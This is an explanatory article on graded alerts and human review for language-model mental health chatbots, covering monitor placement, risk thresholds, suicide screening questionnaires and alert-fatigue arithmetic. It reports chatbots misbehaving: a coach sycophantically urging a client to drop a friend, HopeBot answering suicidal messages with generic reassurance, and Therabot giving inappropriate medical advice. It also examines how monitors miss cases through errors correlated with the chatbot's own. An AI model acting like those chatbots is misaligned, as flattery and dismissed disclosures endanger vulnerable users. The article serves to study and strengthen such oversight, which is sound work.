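# Graded alerts and human review for AI chatbots in mental health care

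## What is monitored, and what a graded alert is

Mental health chatbots are programs that talk with people, by text or voice, about distress, habits and relationships, often using exercises borrowed from psychotherapy. Designers of early chatbots wrote the replies in advance and could check them before release. Newer chatbots run on large language models, which compose each new reply from patterns learned from huge amounts of text, so nobody can check the replies beforehand. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 of these newer systems and traced their particular safety problem to these unscripted replies.

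A monitor is software that checks conversations for signs of danger while the chatbot is in use. It is separate from the part that writes the replies. When the monitor finds a sign of danger, it raises an alert. In a graded system, each alert has a level that determines what happens to the conversation, who sees it and how soon.

### Where the chatbots work

Chatbots built for mental health, as distinct from general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, reach people in three settings. Some people download a stand-alone app such as Sona. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), a company-affiliated study, describes how clinicians respond when Sona's users mention suicide. Such an app is not connected to a user's own therapist, so the company has to supply its own clinicians to answer alerts, even for users who already have care.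 In the study's second phase, 44 of the 73 people whom Sona's clinicians reached after alerts were already receiving mental health support.

Other chatbots are used between therapy sessions. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, runs one as an AI coach. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the coach after about 350,000 conversations. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company and a fourth advises it. The obvious person to receive an alert is the patient's therapist, who can also read the conversations and switch the coach off.

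A chatbot can also work inside a health service. Olisaeloka and colleagues give the example of Limbic Care, which ran within routine group therapy in Britain's National Health Service, where clinicians supervised it and watched for harmful replies.

### Two kinds of danger

A monitor can look for what the user discloses or for what the chatbot does wrong. The live monitor in Grow Therapy's tool looks for disclosures of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), self-harm, psychotic symptoms such as delusions, violence by a partner, and medical emergencies. The chatbot's errors include missing a crisis, encouraging something harmful, and overstepping its role.

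Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, distinguish most clearly between monitoring the user and monitoring the chatbot. ASTRA, the monitor they built at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, has four categories for each. The user categories are thoughts of self-harm, thoughts of harming others, flirting, and using the tool for something other than its purpose. The chatbot categories are encouraging or failing to respond properly to thoughts of self-harm, doing the same with thoughts of harming others, flirting, and making rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks.

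Users often disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly. In the conversations clinicians wrote to test ASTRA, some users describe a plan to kill themselves, while others say only that life is pointless. Sona's designers instructed the chatbot to ask a direct safety question when several subtler signs occurred together, such as hopelessness, feeling like a burden, giving possessions away, and sudden calm after depression.

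A chatbot's errors can seem supportive. Scult and colleagues present a mock conversation in which a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The coach takes the client's side throughout and eventually encourages the client to drop the friend. A search for talk of suicide would miss this conversation, but an automated evaluator rated it unacceptable on three counts, including sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. Olisaeloka and colleagues found more obvious failures. HopeBot, a chatbot for depression screening, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance, and the clinicians supervising Therabot, a therapy chatbot, had to step in 13 times to correct responses such as inappropriate medical advice.

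Different people have to act in the two cases. A clinician should contact a user who discloses a suicide plan, whereas developers need to change a coach that flatters users. Grow Therapy, for example, cut the amount of earlier conversation available to the model because it was adopting the client's view of other people over many turns. The worst conversations contain both dangers, a disclosure and a reply that dismisses it.

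Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, a group of psychiatrists and other researchers, argue in the viewpoint article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that delusions and suicidal crises among chatbot users often develop over days or weeks of dialogue, with no single message that marks the change. They add that any monitor relying only on text is limited, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

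### Three messages, three levels

The simplest graded scheme has three levels: record only, review by a supervisor, and immediate intervention. Suppose a monitor scores each message from 0 to 100 for danger. A threshold is the lowest score that triggers an alert of a given level, and the designers have set it at 40 for review and 80 for intervention. The scores and the messages that follow are invented.

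On Monday a user writes that work has worn her out and that she is sleeping badly. The monitor scores the message at 15 and stores the result. Nobody reads the conversation that day, although a reviewer may see it later in a random sample.

On Thursday she writes that her family would manage better without her. She has not mentioned dying, but feeling like a burden is a recognised warning sign, and the score is 55. The conversation is added to a supervisor's queue. Meanwhile the chatbot keeps talking with her and, ideally, asks her directly about suicide. The supervisor reads the conversation within a set time and decides whether to call her, inform her therapist or close the case.

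On Saturday night she writes that she means to kill herself before morning. The score is 95. The chat stops, and her screen shows crisis resources, which are contact details for emergency help such as the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. A clinician on duty gets the alert and immediately tries to reach her, which is called outreach.

If the designers had set the review threshold at 60, Thursday's message would have been recorded but not read by a supervisor. A threshold of 10 would also have sent Monday's message about tiredness for review. The chatbot's replies can change the alert level too. If it had replied on Thursday by agreeing that the family would cope, a monitor that reads both sides of the conversation should treat the case as more urgent than her words alone suggest.

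Few real systems work exactly like this. ASTRA returns a yes or no for each category instead of a score, so the threshold in effect depends on how the model's instructions define what counts. Grow Therapy's coach checks in with the client at lower levels of concern. At higher levels, the system pauses the conversation, displays the 988 line and notifies the therapist. Sona's monitor has a single crisis label, and the clinician who contacts the user grades the alert. The monitor reads the transcript only after the conversation has ended, so it cannot interrupt one that is going wrong, and the chatbot itself has to respond in the meantime.

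### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" means that a person must act at a set point before the system proceeds or a case is closed. Authors disagree about how many cases must reach that point. Scult and colleagues use the phrase for an expert who reviews every output. This is close to the "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" described in the 2019 guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, as quoted in a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. Therabot worked this way, with clinicians supervising all of its responses. Glasner and colleagues also call their arrangement human in the loop, but Sona's clinicians step in only after an alert. They must then document the outreach and its outcome, and the system keeps prompting them until they do.

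"Human on the loop" means that people oversee the system as a whole and examine only selected conversations. Scult and colleagues favour this for their own product. They argue that people are bad at watching for rare errors, so a clinician who reads hundreds of harmless exchanges may overlook the one that matters. Grow Therapy's reviewers put safety events first, look more often at low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of unflagged ones. Proportional review means giving more human attention to conversations with higher estimated risk and less to the rest.

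The two labels overlap in practice. When Grow Therapy's monitor pauses a conversation, the therapist has to decide whether the client gets access back, so an on-the-loop system has a human in the loop at that point. It is therefore more useful to know which conversations a person sees, and what cannot happen until that person acts, than which label a product carries. For most of the 21 chatbots in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, the studies reported no human monitoring during use.

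### The screening questions behind the levels

Clinicians were using short sets of questions to grade suicide risk well before chatbots were used for therapy, and the people who design and test monitors borrow from three of these sets.

The PHQ-9, or nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, measures depression. In item 9, respondents rate how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being "better off dead or of hurting yourself in some way", from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). In Sona, any answer of 1 or more triggers an alert. The item is convenient because many services already use the questionnaire, but it is imprecise. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*, a review, criticizes it for combining self-harm with wanting to be dead and for not directly addressing whether the person wants to kill themselves. The item therefore does not distinguish passive suicidal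 ideation (a wish to be dead) from active ideation (thoughts of killing oneself).

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) separate these. The current form, the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, has four yes-or-no questions. The first two cover the past few weeks, and are about whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have felt that their own death would make them or their family better off. The other two cover thoughts of killing themselves in the past week and any past suicide attempt. The screen is negative if all four answers are no. Any yes leads to a fifth question, about whether the person is having thoughts of killing themselves right now.

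A no to the fifth question gives a "non-acute positive" screen, and the patient needs a brief safety assessment to decide whether a full evaluation should follow. An adult whose only yes concerns an attempt more than a year ago may not need the brief assessment. A yes to the fifth question gives an "acute positive" screen. The patient then needs an urgent full evaluation, cannot leave before it, and must be kept in sight. Refusing to answer counts as a non-acute positive screen for young people but not for adults. These rules are designed for patients seen in person. Sona's clinicians work remotely, so they try to keep an acutely suicidal person on the phone while a colleague gets in touch with the person's emergency contact where appropriate.

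According to the systematic review *Instruments to assess suicide risk*, the full Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) has five grades of suicidal ideation, in order of increasing severity: a wish to be dead, non-specific thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, intent, and intent with a plan. It also covers the intensity of the thoughts, suicidal behaviour and the lethality of any attempts.

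The short version of Columbia Lighthouse Project's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026) has six questions. Everyone answers the first two, on wishing to be dead and on thoughts of killing oneself. Only people who answer yes to the second are asked questions 3 to 5, on method, intent and a worked-out plan. Everyone then answers question 6, on suicidal acts or preparations. *Piloting a Peer Support Program*, a study that used the scale with patients, sorted the answers into three grades. Low risk covered suicidal ideation without plan or intent. Moderate risk meant a yes to question 3, or to question 6 about an act or preparation more than three months ago. High risk meant a yes to question 4 or 5, or to question 6 about one within the past three months. According to Columbia Lighthouse Project's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, each organisation can set its own thresholds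 for counselling, referral or hospital care.

The tools can give different results for the same person. If the invented user in the Thursday example feels that her family would be better off if she were dead, but does not wish to be dead and has no history of suicidal acts, she is a non-acute positive on the ASQ. Yet she could truthfully answer no to every question on the short Columbia form.

### Right alerts, false alarms and misses

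Researchers can evaluate a monitor with the same arithmetic they use to compare one tool with another. *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item*, by Chung, Hanley and colleagues, compared item 9 with the Columbia scale in 2,677 outpatients with mood disorders. The counts below are calculated from the study's totals and percentages, treating the Columbia result as correct.

| | At risk on the Columbia scale | Not at risk on the Columbia scale | Total |
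|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by item 9 | 233 (right alerts) | 613 (false alarms) | 846 |
| Not flagged | 79 (misses) | 1,752 (rightly left alone) | 1,831 |
| Total | 312 | 2,365 | 2,677 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly dangerous cases that are flagged, here 233 of 312, or 75%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that are not flagged, here 1,752 of 2,365, or 74%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 233 of 846, or 28%. It is much lower than the other two because prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, was 12% in this clinic population. Harmless cases far outnumbered dangerous ones, so the quarter or so of harmless cases that were wrongly flagged made up most of the alerts.

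These figures can vary between studies of the same tool. *Limitations of screening for depression as a proxy for suicide risk* studied 727 adults on medical and surgical wards. The ASQ or another suicide questionnaire identified 116 of them as at risk, and 73 of those had not endorsed item 9. Item 9's sensitivity was therefore about 37%, half of what Chung and colleagues found. A monitor's figures also vary with the danger it looks for. In its test conversations, ASTRA caught every user disclosure of self-harm, but only 74% of the chatbot's inadequate responses to such disclosures.

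Prevalence depends on who the users are and what is counted. In the first phase of the Sona study, 13% of 624 people endorsed item 9. In the second phase, 20.5% of 650 did, after the researchers restricted recruitment to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. The true share of people at risk may well be lower, given how many false alarms item 9 produced in Chung and colleagues' clinics. The share of single messages that indicate risk must be lower still, since even a suicidal person writes mostly about other things.

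False alarms are bad for both users and the people who receive the alerts. Grow Therapy's reviewers found that the monitor was sending people who described panic-like symptoms to crisis resources and needlessly cutting off their conversations. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from a patient-safety site funded by the US government, describes how busy clinicians become desensitised to warnings and then ignore critical ones along with trivial ones. Its remedies include grading alerts by severity and letting only the severe ones interrupt, which is the same idea as the three levels above.

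Alert fatigue is hard to measure. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found an operational definition of it in only one. Most researchers count how often clinicians dismiss alerts, but this cannot separate fatigue from good judgement. A clinician who correctly dismissed all 613 false alarms in the table, and no other alerts, would have a dismissal rate of 72%. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall, from an established baseline, in how often people respond appropriately.

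## How alert levels and monitoring systems are designed

A design that calls for "review by a supervisor" needs to specify which supervisor, by when, and what the chatbot does in the meantime. Designers often leave these details open. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability in applications of language models, in medicine and elsewhere, and found that the studies tend to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system.

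### The choices behind each level

The evidence for an alert can be a single message, a questionnaire answer, something the chatbot wrote, or a pattern such as hopelessness that lasts for several sessions. An alert based on an explicit message is easy to define and test. A pattern is closer to how clinicians think about risk, but the designer has to decide how many sessions must show it and over what period.

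Deciding what should happen to the conversation is harder. If it continues, the chatbot may make things worse. Pausing it stops a bad exchange, but late at night this may also leave the user with nothing else to talk to. Crisis resources are easy to display, but a user who is given a phone number still has to make the call.

The chatbot can also ask a direct safety question. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. The criteria in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) treat detecting a possible risk, clarifying it and guiding the user to human care as separate skills. The user's answer also gives the monitor better evidence. A user who replies "No, I just feel useless this week" belongs on a different alert level from one who replies "I've thought about it", and the monitor could not have distinguished them before they answered.

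An alert must go to someone who can act on it. The user's therapist knows their history but may be asleep, while an on-call clinician is awake but has never met the user. If the first recipient doesn't respond within the time limit, the alert must go to a second. The system also needs a rule for closing cases, because without one, an unanswered alert can look the same in the records as one that a clinician resolved.

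When alert levels depend on a score, someone must choose the thresholds. Chaturvedi and colleagues, writing about detectors of false statements, call this an accountability decision as well as a technical one, and want the reasons for it recorded. Recording them seems at least as important when the error is a missed suicide plan.

The table below fills in these choices for the three levels introduced earlier. It combines features of several designs.

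| Choice | Record only | Review by a supervisor | Immediate intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Distress without a sign of danger, such as tiredness or poor sleep | Indirect signs, a wish to be dead, or hopelessness that persists over several sessions | Stated intent, a suicide plan, or self-harm under way |
| Conversation | Continues | Continues, with a direct safety question | Pauses, or switches to a prewritten crisis response |
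| Crisis resources | Available in a menu | Offered in the chat | Shown at once |
| Who receives the alert | Nobody, though a reviewer may later draw the conversation in a random sample | A supervisor, nurse or treating therapist | A clinician on duty, who may involve an emergency contact or emergency services |
| Time limit | None | Hours, and no more than a day | None allowed: outreach starts at once |
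| Closing the case | Automatic | The reviewer records a decision and the reason for it | The clinician records an assessment and a handoff, or every failed attempt at contact |

The middle column is probably the hardest to get right. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that language models judge obvious risk reasonably well but are inconsistent with subtler disclosures.

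### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can stop a harmful reply altogether only if it checks the message before the chatbot's reply goes out, but the user then has to wait for the check. Areias and colleagues, most of them employees of the health company Sword Health, describe how the company's system limits this wait. A small, fast classifier reads every message together with the earlier conversation, and a slower model examines only the messages that the classifier flags. The team has not yet measured the delay or how much computing the system needs.

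*PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a check of this kind on simulated counselling conversations. A second language model, the judge, read each draft reply and either allowed it or sent it back for rewriting, but never alerted a person. With general instructions about safety, helpfulness and empathy, the judge sent back 0.39% of replies. With a scoring manual for motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out the client's own reasons for change, it sent back 32.67%. How often such a check intervenes can therefore depend heavily on its instructions.

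A clinician on the team compared 48 replies before and after revision and found 30 clearly better, 8 much the same and 10 worse in some respect. Some revisions replaced an open question with a supportive statement. That would be a loss in a safety system, because open questions are one way to detect risk.

A monitor that runs in parallel with the reply doesn't delay it. Scult and colleagues describe Grow Therapy's monitor, a separate language model that evaluates the conversation while the coach talks. *Mind Companion* (2026), an animated therapy character that speaks aloud, also runs its safety analysis in parallel, because long silences would spoil a spoken conversation. A parallel monitor takes about as much computing as a check before the reply. Its typical failure is that a bad reply reaches the user before the monitor has finished, so the pause comes one exchange too late.

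Some designs combine the two positions. In robotics, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) describes a fast check that makes cautious adjustments while a slower reasoning check is still running. A chatbot could similarly send a brief, safe holding message.

A monitor that runs after the conversation ends, as Sona's does, can analyze the whole exchange and needs to process it only once. Its typical failure is that the alert goes out too late, when the user has already closed the app and a clinician has to reach them by phone.

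The amount a monitor reads can vary greatly with its design. If a user sends 20 messages, a monitor that rereads every user message so far whenever a new one arrives reads 210 in total (1 + 2 + 3 and so on up to 20). One that reads only the latest four each time reads 74, and one that waits until the end reads 20. The judge in *PAIR-SAFE* received only the four most recent turns, which saves computing but leaves out anything the user disclosed earlier.

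A monitor can also follow one user's conversations over weeks. Only this kind of monitor can detect a slow decline, though detection takes correspondingly long. Rereading every transcript would be expensive and intrusive, so a designer will probably store a summary of each user instead. One drawback is reduced privacy, since the service keeps a running record of someone's mental state. This approach typically fails when the summary leaves out an important detail. Areias and colleagues did not track risk across conversations, but they name it as a task for future systems.

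### Why designers want a separate monitor

A chatbot that has agreed with a user for an hour is likely to keep agreeing when the conversation turns dangerous, so it helps to have a separate monitor with its own instructions that has not taken part in the conversation. Developers can also test and repair a separate monitor without changing the chatbot, and can keep it when they replace the chatbot's model. Areias and colleagues ran the same monitor with two different chatbots without retraining either.

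When a system has two separate safeguards, one can also catch what the other misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a company-affiliated audit of the chatbot Ash, reports 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that a separate classifier had missed. The chatbot still gave crisis resources in 77 of them. However, the auditors used another language model to find the 80, so the count excludes any conversations that this model also missed.

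How much protection a second part adds depends on whether the two fail on the same conversations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If one part fails with probability p₁, the other with probability p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

probability that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

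Suppose that a chatbot responds badly to 10% of dangerous messages and its monitor misses 5%. If the failures are unrelated, their correlation ρ is zero and 5 in every 1,000 dangerous messages get past both. If the chatbot also fails on every message that the monitor misses, 50 in every 1,000 get past both, even though the monitor is just as accurate.

Building the monitor on a model from a different family is only a partial remedy. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models that judged whether the same statements were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. In the example above, that drop in correlation would reduce the number of messages that get past both from about 29 to 22 in 1,000. Halving the monitor's miss rate, with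 the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce it to about 19. In the experiment, both models accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method, the share was slightly higher for different families.

Other researchers have found similar overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Using a different type of judge may not help either. In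 *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built in another way.

None of these studies used mental health conversations, so the size of the overlap there is unknown. They do suggest that a monitor bought from another vendor is only weakly independent of the chatbot. Giving the monitor evidence that the chatbot lacks, such as a questionnaire answer or a therapist's notes, would probably help more, as would using a monitor that misses fewer cases.

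If a separate monitor alerts a clinician but sends nothing to the chatbot, the chatbot may continue with a breathing exercise beneath a banner that shows a crisis line. Whenever Sword Health's monitor confirms a risk, it therefore gives the chatbot written guidance for the next reply.

### A nurse-led scheme for young people with ADHD

In *AI Therapy Chatbots in Youth With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, Ishibashi and Kubota (2026) propose one of the more complete sets of alert rules, for chatbots that coach children and teenagers with ADHD between appointments. Their article is a viewpoint with no field data. They chose nurses as supervisors because school nurses and care managers already work between the clinic, the school and the home.

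Ishibashi and Kubota want regulators and buyers to sort whole products into risk tiers by intended use. Within a product, the chatbot raises crisis flags. Their example triggers are explicit language about self-harm or suicide, acute emotional dysregulation (feelings the young person cannot bring under control) that persists over multiple sessions, and repeated hopelessness that the chatbot's calming prompts do not relieve. The last two require a monitor that keeps a record of earlier exchanges. Ishibashi and Kubota do not specify how many sessions or repetitions should raise a flag, so a developer would have to choose.

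A high-risk flag alerts a designated nurse immediately if the danger is imminent, and within 24 hours if it is not. The nurse assesses the young person and decides whether to involve a physician, a child psychiatrist, the school's health staff or emergency services. A school nurse who works only on weekdays cannot respond immediately to a flag raised on a Saturday night, so a school would need to arrange cover before switching the chatbot on.

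The record-keeping may be the most useful part. Nurses would document the triage category, the time to escalation, whether follow-up took place, failed contact attempts, and the hours they spent on supervision. A clinic could then see how long its urgent alerts waited and whether one nurse was receiving too many. Ishibashi and Kubota also want payers to fund supervision time, because they expect supervision to be fragile wherever it is treated as an extra.

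A proposed minimum version for poorer schools and clinics has a defined purpose and risk tier, a named person in charge, a clear escalation route and a few indicators. Where there are no school nurses, a community nurse or primary care team could take their role. Those who proposed it acknowledge that nobody has tested the parts together.

### A layered design from 2025

In *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2025), Boit and Patil describe MIND-SAFE, a design that places safety checks at several points around the language model.

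The system first checks the user's message. Keyword spotting and a small classifier, inspired by clinical screening tools, give every message a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the message from the language model and instead shows crisis hotline numbers or contacts a human therapist. This prevents the model from improvising a harmful answer during a crisis, and Boit and Patil want a threshold that minimizes missed cases. The drawback is that a false alarm sends someone who was only using a figure of speech straight to an emergency response.

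Messages below the threshold go to the language model, and a filter checks the draft reply for harsh or commanding language and banned content, including information about lethal means. If the reply fails, the system generates another or uses a prewritten one. It also logs the change so that clinicians can see what the filter did.

A "user state database" stores mood trends, recurring triggers and coping strategies from one session to the next, but not full transcripts. If the database shows that a user has repeatedly encountered triggering content, the system can hand the user over to a therapist or give a predefined safe response. Licensed clinicians also audit anonymised logs at regular intervals. These audits could improve the instructions, but clinicians who find a missed crisis cannot contact the user because the logs are anonymised.

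MIND-SAFE describes the software in more detail than people's roles. Boit and Patil set no numerical threshold, no time limit for the therapist's response and no procedure for closing a case. They plan to test the full design against a simpler chatbot with the same risk detector and reply filter, because leaving these out would be unethical. This reason is fair, but the trial would then measure the value of the personal and therapeutic features and show little about whether the alerts work.

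### An urgency index for trainee therapists

Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, built their system for human therapy. Supervisors of trainee therapists usually review cases at weekly meetings, so by the authors' account an urgent session may wait 72 hours. Their software analyses the face, voice and words in a recorded session and calculates an urgency score from 0 to 1:

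urgency = (0.40R + 0.35S + 0.25(1 − E)) × (1 + V)

R is the estimated probability of risk, S the severity of symptoms and E the therapist's experience, each from 0 to 1. V is volatility, the average size of the change in sentiment from one sentence to the next. A score above 0.7 sends the supervisor an immediate alert with the transcript lines that led to it. Between 0.4 and 0.7, the session gets priority within the current round of supervision. Below 0.4, the session joins the routine queue, and the trainee gets feedback on technique.

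In one of the paper's cases, a high-risk client has a novice therapist, R and S are 0.9, E is 0.2 and V is 0.3. The terms in the first bracket are 0.36, 0.315 and 0.20, which add up to 0.875. Multiplying by 1.3 gives about 1.14, which the system caps at 1, so the supervisor gets an immediate alert.

If the same client had a therapist with the maximum experience and a steady mood throughout the session, the score would be 0.36 + 0.315 = 0.675, just too low for an immediate alert. Sharma and colleagues intend something like this, since they regard a high-risk client as a different case when the therapist is experienced. As a safeguard, any session that reveals suicidal thoughts or abuse bypasses the index and triggers an immediate alert, so the formula ranks only sessions without such disclosures.

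Volatility is a questionable measure of danger. It measures the size of a mood change but not its direction, so sudden relief raises the score as much as sudden despair, and a client who is hopeless throughout gets no increase in score. A special rule sets volatility (V) to 0.4 when a client's words are positive but their face shows distress. In the paper's example, this rule raises a low-risk session's score from 0.283 to 0.395, but the session stays in the routine queue.

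The evidence is thin. The software identified risk correctly in 14 of 22 test sessions (63.6%), which were screening interviews conducted by a virtual agent, not therapy. R and S both came from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts, and V never rose above 0.02, so the test hardly touched V. Five licensed supervisors gave the urgency ratings an average of 3.9 out of 5 for appropriateness. The claimed cut in delay from 72 hours to under 15 seconds compares the wait for a human review with the running time of a program, and leaves out the time it takes a supervisor to open the alert.

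The index would need changes before anyone could use it for a chatbot, because E has no obvious counterpart there. A developer could redefine E as how long the current version has been in use, so that every update brought closer review, but this new index would need its own test.

### What published chatbots include

Few of the chatbots that researchers have built and studied come close to these designs. Olisaeloka and colleagues, who last updated their literature search in July 2025, found that developers put most of their effort into the language model. Twelve of the 21 studies reported fine-tuning (extra training on selected material), and nine reported carefully written instructions.

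Crisis detection was less common. The review describes automated screening for dangerous content in at least five systems: Therabot, Woebot, Clare R, Emohaa and a personal assistant tested in Belgium. Several studies had no means of identifying a crisis. Systems that responded to a crisis usually directed the user to a helpline or emergency service, and Clare R also blocked further use of the app. Three studies offered only general advice to seek help in an emergency.

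By a generous count, seven of the 21 systems in the review had some human oversight. That count includes ComPeer, whose researchers only stayed in contact with participants, and ExpandXR, an augmented-reality treatment that a therapist controls throughout. The review describes moderators reading content flagged by software, the core of a graded alert system, for only two systems, Clare R and Emohaa. Clare R's developers deliberately set its filter to flag too much.

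Only two studies had a formal process for recording adverse events, and none defined what an adverse event was. Five excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which protected participants but also meant that any crisis procedure in those studies would rarely be used. Commercial developers may have unpublished safeguards, so actual practice could be somewhat better than the published evidence indicates. Olisaeloka and colleagues think large services are unlikely to be able to review every message by hand. They recommend what amounts to proportional review, with classifiers picking out the riskier conversations.

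### Risk that builds slowly or shifts

Fixed alert levels work poorly for some kinds of risk. On the invented scale from earlier, a score of 40 sends a conversation for review. A supervisor would never see the conversations of a user who scores 35 every evening for a month, but would see that of a user who scores 41 once after a bad day. Experts also disagree about when a conversation becomes dangerous. Areias and colleagues asked psychologists to mark where risk first appeared in simulated conversations. Among the conversations that at least two psychologists considered unsafe, they chose the same turn in 61% and were more than one turn apart in 25%.

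One solution is to combine evidence over time, as the persistence rules in the nurse-led scheme and the user state database in MIND-SAFE do. On the invented scale, a designer could add a rule that sends a user for review if their average score over seven conversations exceeds 30. That would catch the user who scores 35 every evening. But it would also flag many people with long-standing depression week after week, and reviewers might soon stop reading those alerts closely.

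The level also has to change within a conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbots with simulated teenagers, using criteria that clinicians helped write. These include asking the right follow-up questions and responding appropriately when new information changes the risk. A cautious rule would let the monitor raise the level by itself but let only a person lower it, because users in danger sometimes take back what they have disclosed.

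Some risks that develop slowly may need a different response, not just a lower alert threshold. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) scores conversations on graded scales. It separates acute failures, which need a hard stop or a handoff to human help, from repeated smaller ones, which may need a change in the conversation's direction. Mild daily flattery from a chatbot belongs in the second group and does not call for an emergency response.

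These points are reasons not to judge each message alone, but they don't rule out alert levels. Risk may be continuous, but a clinician still has to decide whether to phone the user that night, and staff need to know in advance when a call is required.

No set of alert levels removes the ambiguity of text that Morrin and colleagues pointed out. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, give the example of a patient with under-treated paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to contact the police would be sensible for most people but may reinforce a delusion in this patient. Their argument concerns the chatbot's reply, but a monitor could just as easily classify the exchange as harmless. They doubt that better instructions or further training can remove the problem, and propose that developers introduce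 chatbots into psychiatry in reversible stages. For a monitor, this would mean rechecking its thresholds with each new group of patients, because a setting that works for stressed students may fail for people with psychosis.

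## How thresholds trade missed crises against false alarms

Lowering a monitor's threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. How many more depends mostly on how rare the danger is.

### Why rare dangers produce so many false alarms

Out of N conversations, prevalence × N are dangerous, and the monitor flags a share of these equal to its sensitivity. The rest are harmless, and the monitor wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. This gives

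true alerts = sensitivity × prevalence × N

false alarms = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × N

Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N and leaves

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and 1% of them involve someone at risk. That makes 100 dangerous conversations and 9,900 harmless ones. A monitor with 95% sensitivity flags 95 of the 100 and misses five. The table compares two levels of specificity, assuming that reading an alert takes six minutes and a reviewer can read for six hours a day.

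| | Specificity 99% | Specificity 97% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 99 | 297 |
| Positive predictive value | 49% | 24% |
| Review time per day | 19.4 hours | 39.2 hours |
| Reviewers needed per day | 4 | 7 |

Lowering specificity by two percentage points doubles the review work without identifying any more users in crisis. The hours include only reading, and phoning a user would take much longer.

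Real figures can resemble those in the left-hand column. In Stamatis and colleagues' company-affiliated audit of Ash, clinicians labeled 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in six (1%). The language model used as a judge flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so its positive predictive value was 55%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A prevalence of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. An alert multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). At 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the ratio is 95, so the odds become 95 to 99, or about even. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, calculate that at 1% prevalence a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach a probability of 10%, 33 to reach 25%, and 99 to reach 50%. They doubt that suicide prediction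 can achieve ratios this high.

Their doubt is about forecasts of who will later die by suicide, based on records such as diagnoses and past treatment. A monitor usually has the easier job of recognising what a user has just written. The judge in the Ash audit had a likelihood ratio of about 119 in the random sample, although six dangerous conversations are too few to estimate it precisely. Inferring danger from vague signs is closer to forecasting, so a monitor will probably be less accurate at it.

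If prevalence drops to 0.1%, the monitor's positive predictive value falls to 9%, even though its sensitivity is still 95% and its specificity is still 99%. It produces about 100 false alarms for every nine or ten true alerts.

### Putting a price on each error

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how bad a miss is in comparison. Suppose a monitor gives a conversation a probability p of being dangerous. If the monitor raises an alert, there is a probability of 1 − p that the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × C(miss). Raising the alert costs no more than staying silent when

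(1 − p) × C(false alarm) ≤ p × C(miss)

Moving the terms in p to one side gives

p ≥ C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

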